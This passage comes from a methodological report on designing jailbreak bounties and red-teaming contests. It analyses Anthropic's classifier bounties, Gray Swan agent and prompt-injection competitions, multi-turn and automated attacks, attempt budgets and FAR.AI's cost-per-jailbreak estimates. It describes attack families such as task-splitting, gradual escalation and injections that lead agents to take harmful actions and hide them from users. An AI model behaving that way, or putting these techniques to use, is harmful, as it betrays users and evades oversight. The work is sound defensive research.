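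| Single topic | Anthropic could specialise the defence in chemical weapons, while a product has to handle many kinds of harm | Understates the risk across the whole product |
| Questions apparently taken in order | Someone stuck on one question could not show that a jailbreak worked on later ones | Understates the number of partial jailbreaks |
| One-week limit | Real attackers can keep going for months | Understates the risk |
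| Volunteers who agreed to report their methods | People who wanted to keep a working jailbreak secret had a reason to stay away | Understates the risk |

All four full passes came in the last two days of the demo, so a longer demo might well have produced more. If Anthropic had closed it after five days, it would have reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, as in the bounty.

The choice of questions also affects what a pass means. The first question asked about precautions and protective equipment for working with a nerve agent. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote on his blog that he had pasted it into R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and got an answer straight away. An attacker who wanted only that information did not need to jailbreak Claude.

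Nobody has measured how large any of these biases were. Anthropic was probably right about the direction of the two it named, but that does not show that the demo as a whole was easier than a real attack.

### Why the contrast is not an experiment

When Anthropic opened the challenge to everyone, it also changed the defended system and the questions, so open access may not be why someone found a universal jailbreak.

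| | Closed bounty | Open demo |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 405 invited people | Anyone |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Goal | Ten CBRN questions | Eight chemical-weapons questions |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | Automated grader on the page |
| Payment | Up to $15,000 per report, with money for partial success | From the third day, two prizes for passing every level |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | "A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet", probably that of October 2024 |
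| Classifiers | Prototype based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Probably the improved version based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | Probably about 0.4 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The entries marked "probably" rest on Sharma and colleagues' description of an improved defence covering chemical weapons, which paired Haiku-based classifiers with the October model. If the demo used that system, its defence was far more permissive than the prototype, and the same jailbreak might have worked against it under the bounty's rules too. The difference could also be chance, since it is only one jailbreak.

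To isolate the effect of the rules, Anthropic would have had to use the same unchanged system and questions for both designs and randomly assign volunteers to them. That would have been expensive, but even just running both designs on the same system would have made the comparison much more informative.

Later summaries can hide these differences. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* (2026) mentions "a bug bounty program" in which someone found one universal jailbreak. This presumably means the demo, because nobody found one in the closed bounty.

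### Should only a universal jailbreak count?

When Anthropic announced the demo, Willison wrote that he was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the defence.

Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because they were mainly worried about non-experts using a model to carry out long technical projects. A non-expert needs detailed help with most of the steps and often can't tell when an answer is wrong. A jailbreak that works on only a few questions leaves them stuck on the rest.

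They illustrate this with a simple model of a project in which every step has to succeed. With an unprotected AI model, the attacker has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the safeguards, they assume from the best participant's results that the attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial one 40% of the time, and that a partial answer gives a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing a step is then

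*0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77*

By this arithmetic, the safeguards make success over 50 steps about 36,000 times less likely. (Sharma and colleagues, who simulated the process, report a reduction of about 100,000 times.) Over three steps, the safeguards cut the chance of success only by about half, from 86% to 46%. The argument for counting only universal jailbreaks is therefore much weaker when the harm takes few steps. The model treats the steps as independent and ignores that an attacker could recover from a bad answer by asking again, so Sharma and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

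Willison's objection applies more to the demo than to the bounty. The bounty paid for partial success and recorded how many questions each reported jailbreak got the model to answer, so its data show partial weaknesses that the headline result omits. The demo's advertised prizes went only to people who passed every level.

Anthropic's later severity scale for cyber jailbreaks does take partial jailbreaks into account. According to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), it distinguishes techniques that work on one prompt, one type of prompt, or everything the attacker asks afterwards. This makes sense for hacking, where help with a single task can be enough to cause damage.

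### Four more systems by 2026

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic returned to a bounty format and tested four versions of the defence. Participants again tried to get eight CBRN questions answered, and the grader again required answers to have half the detail of an unprotected reply. The researchers also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. This count includes some of the partial jailbreaks that Willison thought should matter.

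The first version used separate classifiers for messages and replies, much like the earlier system. The second used an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with the message that prompted it. The third added a classifier that uses less compute to screen every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The fourth, intended for production, replaced that first screen with a probe, a small program that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content.

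| System | Model protected | Queries counted | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

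The production system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability found in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities in the same number of queries at the two-stage system's rate, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement. Even at the rate for separate classifiers, they would have found only about four. A rate per query also depends on how people work, because someone who automates thousands of poor attempts lowers it even if the defence is no better.

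Anthropic also changed the rules partway through. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on, with their grading criteria. This probably helped the attackers, which would make the later results more impressive. But Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for less universal attacks. Participants may then have put less work into attacks that would answer only six or seven questions, which would lower the count of high-risk vulnerabilities.

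A bounty in which no one finds a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. Participants in the bounty for the two-stage system sent 569,000 queries without finding one. But a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A successful jailbreak can also make the model much less capable. The researchers used a set of difficult science questions to test two attacks that split up a request and disguised the reply. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may receive detailed but wrong answers, and a non-expert might not notice.

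Anthropic now runs a standing bounty with much stricter rules than the demo. Under the March 2026 version, Anthropic shares its biology questions only with accepted participants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They need permission to publish the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak they find, even after the company has fixed it. This secrecy keeps dangerous material out of circulation but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the attacks the programme collects resemble those in real use.

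## Choosing the permitted channels, turns and tools

An organiser has to decide where participants may put their text, how long they may talk to the model, whether they may use software to attack it, and which interface they get. Most restrictions make a challenge cheaper or safer to run, but the logs don't show whether an attack family is missing because the rules banned it or because nobody thought of trying it. An organiser can record the difference by listing every family in the target population and marking it as banned, permitted but untried, or tried.

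### Where an attacker's text may enter

The simplest design gives participants only a chat box. The organiser doesn't have to build simulated inboxes or websites, the grader only has to read text, and a successful attack produces a bad answer rather than a bad action. This is enough if the claim is about people who type forbidden requests into a chatbot, but it excludes indirect prompt injection and attacks that arrive in an image, a file or the system prompt.

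The provider of a consumer chatbot writes its system prompt (the model's standing instructions), so a challenge about consumer use can put the prompt out of bounds without weakening its claim. A business that builds on a model through its API (the interface for other programs) usually writes its own system prompt, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can do the same. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence on how much this matters. Beam, the company's open-weight model, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in ordinary conversations. Switching on web search lowered the refusal rate slightly, and ten hostile standing instructions appeared to lower it more. Those instructions were fixed in advance, so the test probably understates what a developer could achieve by revising them after each refusal.

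Image attacks need a model that can read images and a grader that can judge the attacks' effects. Gray Swan ran a separate contest for them, Visual Vulnerabilities, with $60,000 in prizes. Separate contests are easier to grade, but an attack that needs two channels may not fit into either contest.

The 2025 challenge on AI agents was broader. Participants could attack both directly and through the data that an agent's tools returned, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models, of which more than 60,000, or a little over 3%, succeeded. A combined rate depends on the mix of attacks, so an organiser who opens several channels should record which one each attack used and report the results for each channel separately.

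### A contest on indirect prompt injection

Testing content that an agent retrieves takes more preparation, because the organiser has to supply the content, a reason for the agent to read it, and something harmful for the agent to do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition of this kind on Gray Swan's platform, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

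The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. Eighteen involved agents with tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The results leave out four scenarios from a trial round.

Each scenario started with a prewritten conversation in which a user had given the agent an ordinary task. The participant controlled a fixed portion of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page. The agent then had one turn to act, during which it could use its tools several times. To win, the participant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and conceal that action from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action in 39 scenarios, and a language model checked the reply in 34.

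No real user loses money or data under this design, and every participant faces the same situation. The prewritten conversation also makes an attack easy to replay on another model. However, the design leaves out attackers who plant text in several places or change their approach after seeing what the agent does.

Participants also had advantages that real attackers rarely have. They could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally protect their models. These advantages raise the success rates, which Dziemian and colleagues therefore call an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. That claim is too strong, because the concealment requirement lowers the rates and some real attackers may be more skilled than the participants.

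Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models look much weaker when the results are counted by scenario. Participants broke Opus at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37.

The concealment requirement had a large effect on these figures. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply. Only 24% of Opus's harmful actions passed that check, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is therefore roughly eight times Opus's if every harmful action counts, but seventeen times if only concealed ones do. Concealment matters because a user who notices an attack may be able to limit the damage, though it matters less when the agent has already sent the money or deleted the files.

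The choice of channel also affected the comparison. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.13% on screen-operating agents and 2.51% on coding agents. Gemini's rate on screen tasks was 16.2%, nearly twice its rate on tool tasks. Without the screen tasks, Gemini would still have been the most vulnerable model, but by a much smaller margin. Three models could not read images and skipped the screen tasks, so their overall rates cover only 29 scenarios.

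The channels also differed in realism, because the coding scenarios drew on transcripts from real coding tools while parts of the others were simulated. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding agents resisted better because the models had seen similar material in safety training. If so, some of the difference in resistance comes from how the organisers built the scenarios.

The most successful strategies also varied by kind of agent. Dziemian and colleagues listed the top three for each kind, and only one strategy appeared on more than one list. A contest limited to coding agents would therefore have been a poor guide to how people attack an email assistant.

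### Which attacks work on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on the 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus.

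CAISI also highlights this one-way pattern, which matters when an organiser decides which models to include. A contest on weak models is cheap to run and produces many successful attacks, but those attacks may reveal little about a stronger model. Strong models yield fewer attacks, which are more likely to work elsewhere. However, the estimate for Opus rests on only 44 attacks. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to the next during the competition, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

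Some attacks failed when repeated, even on the model they had originally beaten. The organisers had tested each attack only once, so some successes were partly luck. Replaying every winning attack several times would separate reliable attacks from lucky ones, though it would take more time and compute.

The transfer results also show that counting successes can exaggerate the variety of attacks. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. A measure of coverage should count that group as one family.

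### One turn, many turns or many conversations

If a challenge allows only one message per conversation, each attempt costs little to run, the grader reads one reply, and the organiser can easily repeat the attack on another system. This limit also excludes task-splitting and gradual escalation, where the attacker starts with harmless questions and works towards a forbidden one.

An early study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), suggested that limiting attacks to one message misses a lot. Experienced red-teamers attacked four defences applied to a small Llama model, using a chat interface with no limit on turns. They had 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests. If the first person did not fully succeed, or a reviewer rejected the result, another could start over. The researchers also ran six automated single-message attacks.

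On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, the red-teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. Of their successful attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn. The published collection contains 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations, or about five per conversation.

These results don't isolate the effect of extra turns, because they also compare people with programs. Separating the two effects would require a group of people limited to one message, which the researchers suggest as future work. The 91.62% reflects how people worked when they could have a conversation, and some of them might have succeeded with one carefully written message if the rules had required it.

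*MultiBreak* (2026) compares the two more closely, testing single messages from an automated generator and conversations of two to six turns on the same harmful goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five harm categories where single messages did worst, six turns raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. But the benchmark groups its conversations by the number of turns a successful jailbreak needed. If it kept only conversations that had already worked on some model, the comparison favours them. A better generator of single messages might also have narrowed the gap.

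*M2S* (2025), by contrast, condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, which often did as well as the original conversations or better. So when a model resists single-message attacks in a contest, participants may have missed a message that would have worked.

The two findings can both be true, because finding an attack is a different problem from delivering it. *M2S* condensed its prompts from conversations that somebody had already worked out. A participant limited to one message can learn from a series of failed attempts, or practise on another model, and then submit the finished version. A casual visitor who makes three attempts probably won't. The one-message rule therefore loses fewer attacks when participants are skilled and persistent.

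A longer conversation also gives the attacker more chances. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn method may outperform another because it writes better prompts, chooses better when to retry or change direction, or just searches for longer. Limits on attempts affect comparisons as much as limits on turns, so an organiser who wants to measure the effect of turns should give single-turn and multi-turn attackers the same total number of messages, for example ten separate messages or one conversation of ten.

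Organisers can judge whether a turn limit was too low by checking when successes occurred. If a third of the successes in a five-message contest come on the fifth message, participants were probably still making progress when the conversation ended, and a longer limit would have produced more successes. If nearly all successes come by the third message, the limit probably excluded little, at least for the people who took part. A one-message contest can't provide this evidence, and its logs may just contain many slightly different versions of the same prompt.

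Some attackers split a task across separate conversations or accounts and combine the answers themselves. A grader that reads the conversations one at a time won't record a success. To include these attacks, an organiser has to let participants submit several conversations as one entry and grade the combined answer. The organiser also has to link each participant's conversations, which takes work and raises privacy questions. But a provider that relies on account monitoring can't test that defence without this design.

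### By hand, by script or with an AI assistant

Many contests allow only handwritten attacks. Huntr's $15,000 challenge, *Inside Job*, has one hard rule, "humans only". Participants must type every attack themselves, and anyone who uses a bot, script, scanner or fuzzer (a program that tries large numbers of varied inputs) loses their standing and is banned. Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge also required manual submissions. Its *DEF CON 33* contest allowed unlimited attempts but asked participants not to use bots, so in practice the limit was how fast a person could work.

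Such rules keep computing costs down and stop the contest from favouring whoever can afford the most queries. They also exclude any attack that depends on volume, such as trying thousands of small variations or using software to optimise a trigger.

Banning automation can lower the share of tasks that attackers solve. Mulla and colleagues compared manual and automated attacks on Crucible, the contest platform, counting each user's work on one task as a single case. Users eventually solved 47.6% of the tasks they worked on entirely by hand and 69.5% of those where they automated at least some sessions. Within the second group, they solved 76.9% when they only used automation and 63.1% when they combined it with manual work.

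Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the two groups used very different attacker budgets. Because the researchers also labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, the categories partly reflect persistence, which may explain some of the automated group's advantage.

Automation was also more common on harder tasks, since users had little reason to write a script for a puzzle they could solve in two minutes. Successful manual attackers took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6, but much of that difference could come from people solving the easy tasks by hand. Mulla and colleagues call manual work 5.2 times faster, although the ratio of those medians is nearly eight.

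Comparing users on the same task avoids that problem. On a task called deeptweak, nine of the 16 users who automated some of their work solved it, while none of the other 17 users did. If automation had been banned, the organizers might have concluded that nobody could break that system. The sample is small and users chose their own methods, but those who automated also did better on most of the other tasks.

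Crucible's results may not fully apply to requests for harmful content. Many of its tasks involve extracting a hidden string, which a program can check immediately. A script used to obtain instructions for a weapon needs some way to tell a useful answer from a plausible but wrong one.

Automated testing of harmful requests also shows that an attacker can fail on most attempts and still reach most goals. Reflection had Gray Swan attack Beam with Shade, a program that searches for working attacks. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but Shade found at least one working attack in most scenarios for cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection. A person who stopped after eight attempts would have missed many of these. For biological and chemical weapons, Shade broke fewer than half of the scenarios.

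AI assistants make "handwritten" harder to define. A participant can ask a chatbot for ideas, or have it write the whole attack and then type out the result. A platform can detect a script by its speed and regular timing, but those signs wouldn't reveal a chatbot's help with an attack typed by hand. A humans-only rule therefore excludes high-volume automation more reliably than AI assistance.

Other contests let participants use agents openly. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle*, a computer hacking contest, lets them deploy AI agents at any point, to find out where agents do better than people. A middle option is to require a human to drive any agent. This preserves human judgement and allows attacks that need some automation, but the organiser has to define "drive". The rule excludes almost nothing if participants can choose a goal and leave an agent running overnight, but it excludes most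 high-volume attacks if they must approve every submission.

Under any of these rules, the organiser should ask participants what tools they used and record the answer with each attack. It can then report results separately for people who worked by hand, used an assistant or ran a script. If real attackers mostly use assistants and only a few participants did, a combined success rate will hide the mismatch.

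Rules about the form of an attack can also exclude families of attacks, even when they don't restrict tools. Two of Huntr's three tasks require the model to reveal internal details in plain text, so an attack that extracts them in encoded form doesn't count. The contest also gives prizes for using the fewest tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), so its winning entries will tend to be short. A long attack that works reliably may never appear in the data, because its author shortened it before submitting.

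### Consumer interface or API

A consumer app and an API can give access to the same model but allow different attacks. Through an API, a developer can often write the system prompt and send large numbers of requests. Li and colleagues note that some APIs also let users see the probabilities behind the model's output or edit its earlier replies. Their red-teamers couldn't do either of these things, or write the opening of a reply for the model to continue. These limits suited a study of people using a chatbot but would have been too strict for a claim about developers.

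The consumer app already exists, and participants can attack the same filters, search tools and saved memories that real users encounter. However, the provider may update the app during the challenge, so an attack that worked on Monday might fail on Friday. The organiser should record the app version with each attempt or keep the version fixed throughout the challenge.

Offering both a web chat and an API can help explain the results. Crucible had both, with sample code for the API, so Mulla and colleagues could compare manual and scripted work. A challenge with only a web page discourages scripts even if the rules allow them, because participants first have to automate the page. An organiser might then mistake the effect of the interface for a preference for working by hand.

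In many contests, participants type into the organiser's own page, which passes their text to the model, rather than using the consumer app or the API directly. Dziemian and colleagues used this arrangement and let participants fill in only one part of a prewritten conversation, which gave them less freedom than API users have. The vendors' filters were off, so the models had less protection than many products give them. The organisers also disabled extended reasoning for most models so that models without it could compete fairly. This makes the models easier to compare but the results harder to apply to products people use.

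Organisers have started to reduce this gap. Reflection reports that the injection contest has run repeatedly since late 2025. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty that tests models inside production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. It calls this the most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, though as a sponsor it has an interest in saying so. A contest on real harnesses can find weaknesses in how a product handles files or permissions, but when an attack fails, it is harder to tell whether the model or the harness stopped it.

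### What each restriction rules out

The restrictions below don't affect a claim that a working jailbreak exists, but they can undermine claims about costs, comparisons and rates. If the budget forces a restriction, the organiser can narrow the claim to match or separately test the attack families it excludes.

| Restriction | Attack families lost | Claim no longer supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages only | Indirect prompt injection, and attacks through images, files or the system prompt | An agent can safely read untrusted email or web pages |
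| No control of the system prompt | Attacks by a hostile developer or operator | Business customers can't easily misuse the model |
| No images or files | Attacks hidden in uploads, or split between an upload and a message | A product that accepts uploads resists attack |
| One fixed place for injected text and one agent turn | Injections spread over several sources, or adapted to what the agent does | Long-running agents resist persistent attackers |
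| Attack must stay concealed | Injections that the user notices, including those noticed too late | Injections cause harmful actions at rate x |
| One message per conversation | Gradual escalation, and splitting a task over several messages | Breaking a chatbot costs at least x hours |
| One conversation per entry | Splitting a task over conversations or accounts | Account monitoring stops attackers who spread out their requests |
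| Handwritten attacks only | High-volume search and machine-optimised triggers | Attackers who can write a script need at least x hours |
| Consumer app only | Edited replies, prewritten openings and attacks that use output probabilities | The API is as safe as the app |
| Organiser's own page, with product filters off | Attacks on the product's own features, such as saved memory | Attacks on the real product succeed at rate x |

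## Setting attempts, feedback and the defender's response

After settling the channels and tools, an organiser must decide how many attempts participants get, what they learn after each one, and whether the defender may react during the challenge. Changing the number of attempts can move the reported success rate from 1% to nearly 100%, even with the same model and attacks.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

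Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, so it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent (the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next), the chance that all *K* of them fail is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *K* times. The attacker reaches the goal unless every attempt fails, so the chance of at least one success is

*1 − (1 − p)^K*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p* = 1%), an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

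An average success rate is not enough to predict this growth, because goals differ in difficulty. Suppose *p* is 1% for every goal on system A, while on system B it is 2% for half the goals and 0% for the rest. Both systems average 1% per attempt.

| Attempts at each goal | Share of goals broken on system A | Share of goals broken on system B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
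| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

To distinguish the two systems, the organiser needs many attempts at each goal, not just one, and has to record the results for each goal separately.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in two small Llama 2 models. They sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests at various temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's wording is). The average chance that a single reply was harmful stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of a harmful reply to a small chance.

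The formula applies to people as well as attempts. If one attacker in 100 would break a system in a weekend, a challenge with 300 attackers has a 95% chance of at least one break. The same safeguard is therefore more likely to fail in a large challenge than in a small one if a single break counts as failure.

Attempts in real campaigns are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from refusals gets better with each attempt, while one who keeps resending slight variations of a bad idea gains little. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not hold for attacks that adapt or requests of unequal difficulty. The formula is best used to check whether extra attempts alone could explain a gap between two results. An organiser who wants to know what happens after 100 attempts should allow that many instead of relying on the formula.

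More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. A grader that wrongly passes 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100 such replies. Nguyen and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any jailbreak. A simple check for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, while a language model that also judged how specific and convincing the replies were counted 25. In their main benchmark, neither grader had counted any of these plain requests as a success on that model.

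### 392 tries against one

Extra attempts also skewed the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. One method generated eight replies under each of 49 settings of the model, 392 in total, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the grader. The other method, GCG, used 500 steps to optimise a string of characters to add to the request, but submitted only one reply, generated with the final string. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using the strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

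Even then, the two methods would have had the same number of replies but not necessarily the same budget. GCG needs a lot of computation to find its strings, and Nguyen and colleagues note that helper models and long replies also use resources that aren't reflected in the number of replies. An organiser comparing attackers or systems should therefore state how effort is measured and keep the amount equal across the comparison.

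Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing the budget. An attack that rewrites requests beat one that uses nested fictional scenarios by 32 percentage points when the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 replies per goal and the other only one. When both could generate up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. But the researchers also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

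A useful control is to send the plain request as many times as participants are allowed to try. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 requests, sampling 50 replies to each from a Llama 2 model at a high temperature, and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

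### 1.8 million attempts on 22 models

In the 2025 agent challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, the success rate depends heavily on whether one counts attempts or goals. Nearly 2,000 participants tried to make the agents carry out 44 forbidden behaviours, such as leaking a patient's records, and about 3.4% of their attempts succeeded. Gray Swan reports rates from 1.47% of chats for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. However, participants got every model to carry out every behaviour, so the success rate by goal was 100% for all 22 models.

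That 100% is the combined result of all participants. They made an average of about 1,860 attempts on each of the 968 combinations of model and behaviour. If the attempts were independent, even a combination with a success rate of 0.2% per attempt would have had a 98% chance of being broken at least once. A lone attacker can make far fewer attempts.

The top five participants on the leaderboard had probably broken everything that counted towards the ranking. Each had 924 distinct breaks, which is exactly 44 behaviours on 21 models, and Gray Swan separated them by speed. A count of goals can't distinguish between attackers who have all reached the maximum or between models that have all failed completely.

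Timing complicates comparisons between the models too. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 near the end, and it received 13,958 chats, compared with 110,089 for the most resistant model. Zou and colleagues warn that the late addition may have inflated the success rate of attacks against o3, presumably because participants already had attacks that worked on other models. The organisers also released new behaviours in four weekly waves, so participants had less time for the later ones. Any measure of effort should count from when each model or behaviour became available.

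Zou and colleagues also measured success by number of queries, using replayed attacks rather than the live attempts. They used a stricter grader to select 4,700 winning attacks, up to five for each combination of behaviour and model, and replayed them on 19 models. With one query, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten, most models, including some that had not been in the contest, broke their rules on close to 100%.

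These figures describe an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks. They are little guide to how long it takes to discover one, which for these attacks took a large crowd a month. For a safeguard that people will attack for years, the effort of discovering an attack and the effort of reusing it both matter, because people who copy a known attack can skip the discovery.

### Measuring effort, including the failures

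A curve showing the share of goals broken after a given number of attempts, hours or dollars is more informative than a single rate. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) draws such curves for AI agents, counting the strategies tried before the first success. It uses survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The survival function gives the probability that a goal is still unbroken after a given number of strategies, and the discovery function gives the probability that it has been broken. The area under the discovery curve, up to the limit on strategies, summarises the result in one number, which is larger when attackers find jailbreaks earlier.

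If nobody breaks a goal in 100 attempts, the organiser knows only that breaking it takes more than 100. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving the goal out of the results, or recording it as broken on the hundredth attempt, makes the system look easier to break than it is.

Suppose a participant may make up to 100 attempts at each of ten goals. The participant achieves four of them, after 10, 20, 40 and 80 attempts, gives up on two after 30 attempts each, and fails at the other four after using all 100. The four successes took an average of 37.5 attempts, but that average excludes 460 of the 610 attempts made.

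The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard tool in medical studies, uses all ten goals. At each break, it takes the share of goals still under attack that survived, then multiplies these shares together:

*9/10 × 8/9 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.53*

The third fraction has a denominator of six because, by the fortieth attempt, the participant had broken two goals and abandoned two more. An estimated 47% of goals would be broken within 100 attempts, so the median goal would take more than 100. This assumes that the abandoned goals were as easy to break as the others. People probably give up on harder goals, so 47% may be too high. Counting the abandoned goals as unbroken gives 40%, and the organiser can report both figures.

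*TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler measure, dividing the average effort per goal by the success rate. In the example, the participant averaged 61 attempts per goal and broke 40% of the goals, which gives 152.5 attempts per success. This measure counts failed attempts, but it depends heavily on the attempt limit. If the participant had made 1,000 failed attempts at each of the four surviving goals, the result would have been about 1,050 attempts per success. *TRACE* also divides the effort per success by the effort needed to break the same model without defences, which shows how many times more effort a jailbreak takes when the defences are in place.

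A curve for all attacks combined can hide an attack that needs little computing. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computing an attacker needs to reach a 50% risk of a harmful answer. Moving from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion raised this requirement about 20-fold for the GCG attack, but only 2.7-fold for another attack, JailBroken. Against the larger model, JailBroken needed about a twentieth of the computing that GCG did. A developer who tested only GCG would have greatly overestimated the computing needed to break the larger model.

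Published averages sometimes leave out censored observations. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a challenge in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. Their emails had to reach the assistant, get past its defences and make it send a message the user had not requested. In the first phase, teams made an average of 89 submissions before first beating a text classifier and 506 before first beating a language model that acted as a judge. But these averages include only teams that eventually succeeded. On the one level that required stealing data, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of teams that tried beat the classifier and 32% beat the judge. The average for the judge therefore leaves out more of the teams that struggled, so the true gap between the two defences is probably wider.

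The number of submissions also varied widely between teams. For the judge, the standard deviation was 948, almost twice the average, so any one team's effort would have been a poor guide to what others needed.

Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to compare defences by the share of teams that beat them. Teams often developed an attack on one version of the task and then reused it on another, which made the second version look easy when measured by submissions. The share of teams counts each team once, but it still depends on which teams chose to attempt each version.

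### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July, measures an attacker's effort in dollars. It models an attacker who tries random combinations of known techniques. The attacker first tests each combination on eight harmful requests from one domain and discards it unless at least four succeed. The attacker then tests the remaining combinations on a larger sample, 103 requests in total, and stops at the first one that works on at least 75%.

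The estimated cost is the price of one attempt, multiplied by the attempts needed per combination and the number of combinations the attacker expects to try. The calculation also discounts near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick expose fewer weaknesses than ten different tricks. It gave these costs:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
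| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's headline figures are lower, at $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They come from a simpler method, which divides testing costs by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Random search found 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini, each universal in at least one domain. The two methods give the same order of models but different orders of domains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, whereas in the table above it is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed.

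The announcement also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". That is wrong according to the technical report's figures, because no tested combination was universal against Grok in biology.

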